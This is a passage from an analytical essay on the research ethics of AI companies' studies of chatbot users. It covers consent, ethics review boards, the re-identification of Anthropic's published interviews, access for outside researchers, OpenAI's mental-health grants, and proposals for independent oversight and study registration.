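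Chandra and colleagues report that staff checked each week that people were doing the daily task and contacted those who weren't. In their methods section, they don't say what staff would do if they read a message about suicide, or how they would support somebody who was upset when the study ended. The team may have had a plan and not published it, but readers should be able to see the plan for a study that recruited people with mental health conditions and asked them to discuss their struggles.

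Anthropic has interviewed far more people, but about their opinions. *What 81,000 people* describes a week in December 2025 when the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people accepted. Anthropic had earlier tested the interviewer in 1,250 interviews with working people, all of which it published with the participants' consent.

Removing names from Anthropic's published interviews did not keep every participant anonymous. Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that Tianshi Li, a computer scientist there, used an ordinary language model to analyze 24 interviews in which scientists had mentioned specific studies. She matched a quarter of the interviews to a particular paper, and in some cases to the scientist. Anthropic replied that participants had known their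 answers would be public. But people who agree to have an interview published without their name have not agreed to be identified, and a person describing a romance with a chatbot would have more to lose than a scientist describing lab work.

Anthropic's interviews could also become a long-term study. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may compare a person's answers across several interviews to see how their views change, and combine them with summaries of how that person uses Claude. It may share answers with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices the person makes during the session. It may also use the answers to train its models, and its general privacy policy covers deletion. Each interview is voluntary, so people can refuse each time, much as they would under process consent. This only works if each invitation reminds them that Anthropic may compare their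 new answers with their old ones.

### Ethics boards inside companies

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs its Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) within the company, but outside academics staff and chair it, according to *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). The committee approved the paper's experiment, in which nearly 5,000 people gave consent and then played an online game for 15 to 35 minutes.

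HuBREC also approved *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a study that used wildlife photographs and paid participants £7 for less than half an hour. The researchers warned participants that they might see predators with their prey, and promised that there would be no penalty for declining. These precautions are sensible for a short task, but they are little evidence of how the committee would handle a three-year study of people using an affectionate chatbot.

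*Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends independent review before any data collection, by a group that includes scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics. None of the three companies' arrangements is fully independent. Microsoft's board belongs to the company. WCG is a separate business, but its clients pay it and can switch to another reviewer. HuBREC is Google's own committee, although its outside academics don't depend on Google for their careers, which should make it easier for them to refuse a study.

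The table compares what the companies have published about six studies. "Not stated" means the company's main account of its methods or terms doesn't cover the point, so the company may have unpublished rules.

| Study | Consent | Opting out | Ethics review | Response to distress | Deletion | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conversations and survey | Optional survey; data policy for conversations | Not stated for conversations | None named | Not stated | Kept labels, not conversations | Paper and classifier instructions |
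| OpenAI and MIT: trial | Explicit | Not stated in OpenAI's paper | WCG, a commercial board | Not stated in OpenAI's paper | Not stated in OpenAI's paper | Registered in advance; two papers |
| Microsoft: five weeks | Explicit | People could leave and keep their pay | Microsoft's own board | Not stated | Not stated | Paper |
| Anthropic: conversations | None described for the main sample | Not stated | None named | Results don't identify users | Not stated | Post and appendix |
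| Anthropic: interviews | Voluntary, with some choices about sharing | People can ignore the invitation | None named in the terms | Safety staff may review flagged sessions | General privacy policy | Summaries; some full interviews |
| Google DeepMind: wildlife photographs | Voluntary | No penalty for declining | HuBREC | Warning beforehand | Collected no identifying data | Paper |

The companies say the most about consent and publication, and the least about how they respond to participants in distress. This is a serious gap because participants can't judge from a consent form whether anyone will respond if they need help at night. A company could easily close the gap by publishing its plan for handling distress with its results.

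### Letting outside researchers in

Everything in that table comes from the companies or their partners. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford told her that no independent source can corroborate that data. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public project that collects and analyses real AI conversations.

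Anthropic tried giving outsiders more control in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. Its early results suggest that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, though this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

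The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. By contract, the company could review their work only for user privacy, potential to aid misuse, confidential information and accuracy. These are good terms, and a university negotiating the example study's contract could start from them.

Anthropic still had a lot of control over what the researchers saw. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic picked research groups it already knew and trusted, and its staff made the final decision on what data to share. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. They also withdrew all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading results. Their suspicion may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers could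 not check it because no outsider saw the conversations.

Anthropic tested the privacy protections by giving specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit to try to identify somebody from the results, and they failed. The test covered summaries of many people's conversations from a short period, and Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the risks if it ever supported longitudinal research. The coding sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, but the company doesn't say the same of the half million ordinary conversations that Stanford and Oxford studied.

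Linthicum, who favours this kind of partnership, works at Anthropic, as does one of the six co-authors of the Stanford report. The other five are academics. These affiliations don't change the fact that companies hold the data. The workshop behind the report included staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI, and participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should encourage and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. Companies that take part in such discussions may design better studies. But a research partner has a reason to keep the company happy, so someone else should oversee the partnership.

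### When a company pays for the research

In December 2025 OpenAI offered outside researchers money instead of data. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced up to $2 million in total, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000 each, and later reported more than 1,000 entries. A panel of "internal researchers and experts" chose the winners. The call for proposals set no terms for ethics review, access to ChatGPT data or freedom to publish.

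Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, argue that such grants make a company look responsible while paying for research too small to settle anything. They note that the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. At that price, OpenAI's whole programme would pay for about three projects. They add that OpenAI is withholding its records of how people use ChatGPT, which are what researchers need most.

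The example study supports their point about size. If each participant earned $75 for each of 12 questionnaires, the payments alone would come to:

2,000 × 12 × $75 = $1.8 million

The largest OpenAI grant would cover 111 participants, with nothing left for a clinician. Small grants can still pay for useful work, such as interviews or a list of slang people use when in distress, and OpenAI asked for work of that kind. Criticism of the grants' size is strongest if the company presents such projects as an answer to whether its chatbot harms people.

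Matias and Epps also report that, in their own work, grieving families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists who took those companies' money. They suggest that AI companies give 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, following the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share to study the ethics of genetics. This would raise far more than $2 million, but the research would be independent only if someone other than the companies chose the projects.

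#### The study of falling out of love

One OpenAI grant shows how a study's funding source can affect participants' trust. University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Faculty members Sandra Langeslag and Necdet Gürkan team up for interdisciplinary research* (2026) announces a $100,000 study of people who are in love with AI companions. An online survey will ask participants how they feel and whether they want to be more or less in love. In the lab, researchers will measure brain activity as people look at pictures of their AI companion, a human partner if they have one, a friend and a stranger. They will also test ways to strengthen or weaken the love. Gürkan says they will report the findings to OpenAI, which will use them to adjust its products.

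The plan angered some people who value relationships with AI. In *Love Regulation Is Conversion Therapy*, an essayist who writes as theposthumanist argues that OpenAI wants to weaken these attachments because they create obligations to users, such as those who grieved when it retired popular models. The essayist also objects that Langeslag had publicly called it "worrying" that some people prefer an AI partner, and doubts that participants will understand the study's purpose.

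The comparison with conversion therapy goes too far. The researchers will test ways to increase love as well as reduce it, and someone who can't sleep after losing a companion may welcome a way to feel less. OpenAI's interests are also less clear than the essay suggests, because people in love with a chatbot are likely to keep paying for it. Researchers often worry about what they study, and registering the analysis plan in advance would help keep Langeslag's concern from shaping the results.

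The objection about consent is much stronger. A person who is happy with an AI companion could come to the laboratory out of curiosity, try a technique for loving the companion less, and find that the technique works. The consent form should name OpenAI as the funder on its first page, say that the company will receive the findings, and let participants refuse any technique meant to change their feelings in a direction they don't want. The researchers should also phone participants a week later. These changes would cost almost nothing, and a panel of people with AI companions would probably have asked for them.

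### Who could watch over the companies?

In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", internal committees that would examine studies of customers much as ethics boards examine research. The main advantage is that such a board could review product tests, which companies don't call research and the Common Rule usually doesn't cover. It could also meet every week and would already know how the chatbot works. But the company would appoint the board and could ignore it. Outside members and published decisions would help, since a company would find it awkward to explain why it had overruled its board.

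An independent board with the power to stop a study would protect people better. In a joint study, a university can get that power through a contract, as the example study would. When a company works alone, only a law could require this oversight. Companies test too many small changes for an outside board to examine each one, so the law would need a threshold. It could reasonably cover any test lasting more than four weeks that changes how affectionate a chatbot is, whether it claims feelings, or how it responds when someone tries to leave. To keep boards from depending on the companies they review, all the companies could pay into one fund, and a regulator could assign each study to a board.

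Participant panels notice different problems. Someone who has lost an AI companion to an update will see that a Friday evening is a bad time to switch versions. But a panel shouldn't have the final say on safety, because its most enthusiastic members may want the chatbot to continue despite almost any risk. In the example study, a panel of ten could include three people who had given up an AI companion, and it could raise its concerns directly with the ethics board as well as with the researchers.

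Public registration is the least expensive proposal. OpenAI and MIT registered their trial's questions before it began. If every company had to register its experiments on users' well-being, outsiders would know which results were never published. Without registration, a company could run 20 studies of a harmless but useless feature, expect about one to show a significant effect by chance, and publish only that one. Companies will object that registration reveals their plans to competitors, but the register could keep an entry sealed until the experiment ends, or for a year at most. Registration can't replace a board because it wouldn't protect anyone while a study was running.

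The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines to study widespread risks, including harm to mental well-being. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators approve the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. This improves on Anthropic's pilot, in which the company picked its own partners. In December 2025, Matias and Epps wrote that European regulators were still deciding whether these rules would apply to OpenAI. Many companion apps are too small to be covered. Data access also lets researchers find harm only after it has happened, and gives them no power over experiments still running.

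#### California's law and the new research coalition

California's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have and publish a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. These duties would help participants in the example study, because the company would need a crisis plan whether or not an ethics board asked for one. But the law doesn't require anyone to approve, register or monitor an experiment. A count of referrals also can't show whether a new version of the chatbot left people worse off, since the number could rise because the company got better at spotting distress.

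The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference in October 2026 at the University of North Carolina. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that participants agreed on seven urgent areas of research, including attachment, dependency and child development. They plan to share research infrastructure, keep a running review of the evidence and coordinate funding. Policy and legal groups promised to work with psychologists on ways to test AI products for safety.

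The coalition's role is coordination, and it has announced no power to review or stop anyone's research. It may still help the boards that have that power. For example, if researchers agreed on how to measure dependency, boards could compare results across studies. The coalition would be a poor overseer because several of its backers campaign against technology companies, and it describes itself in its own literature review as joining research with advocacy. A company could reasonably question whether it would judge the company's study fairly.

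### Does review delay knowledge that people need?

The main objection to all this is that companies release new chatbots to millions of people without waiting for research, so anything that slows research leaves those people unprotected for longer. Suppose a more affectionate chatbot makes one user in 100 noticeably worse each year, and a million people use it. If a study would persuade the company to fix the problem, each month of delay would harm:

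1,000,000 × 1% ÷ 12 ≈ 830 people

Anthropic's pilot shows that safeguards take time even when everyone wants the study to go ahead. The work began in February 2026, and by August two of the three groups were still finishing their reports. Anthropic calls the process slow and resource-intensive, although most of the checks it describes were its own privacy and legal reviews, not an ethics board's.

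Two months of review would add less than 6% to a three-year study. Review can also save time by catching a flaw before anyone enrols. Phang and colleagues say that if they repeated their trial, they would add a group of people who didn't use a chatbot. A reviewer could have suggested this at the start.

More worryingly, stricter rules could make companies stop publishing. Facebook and OkCupid drew anger because they disclosed their experiments, and under the Common Rule's definition, a company that keeps its results to itself can say it wasn't doing research. Rules that apply only to published studies would reward secrecy. The duty to get a review should therefore depend on what a company does to its users. For example, giving a warmer chatbot to a million customers should require at least as much review as giving it to 1,000 volunteers.

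Review should also be quicker when the risk is low. A board could decide within ten working days on a study that only labels past conversations, using a standard form that covers consent, privacy and what happens if the software detects an emergency. For the example study, it could approve a first group of 100 people within the same deadline, to use the chatbot for four weeks with a clinician on call. The board could then finish its full review during those four weeks and use the group's results to decide whether the other 1,900 people should join.
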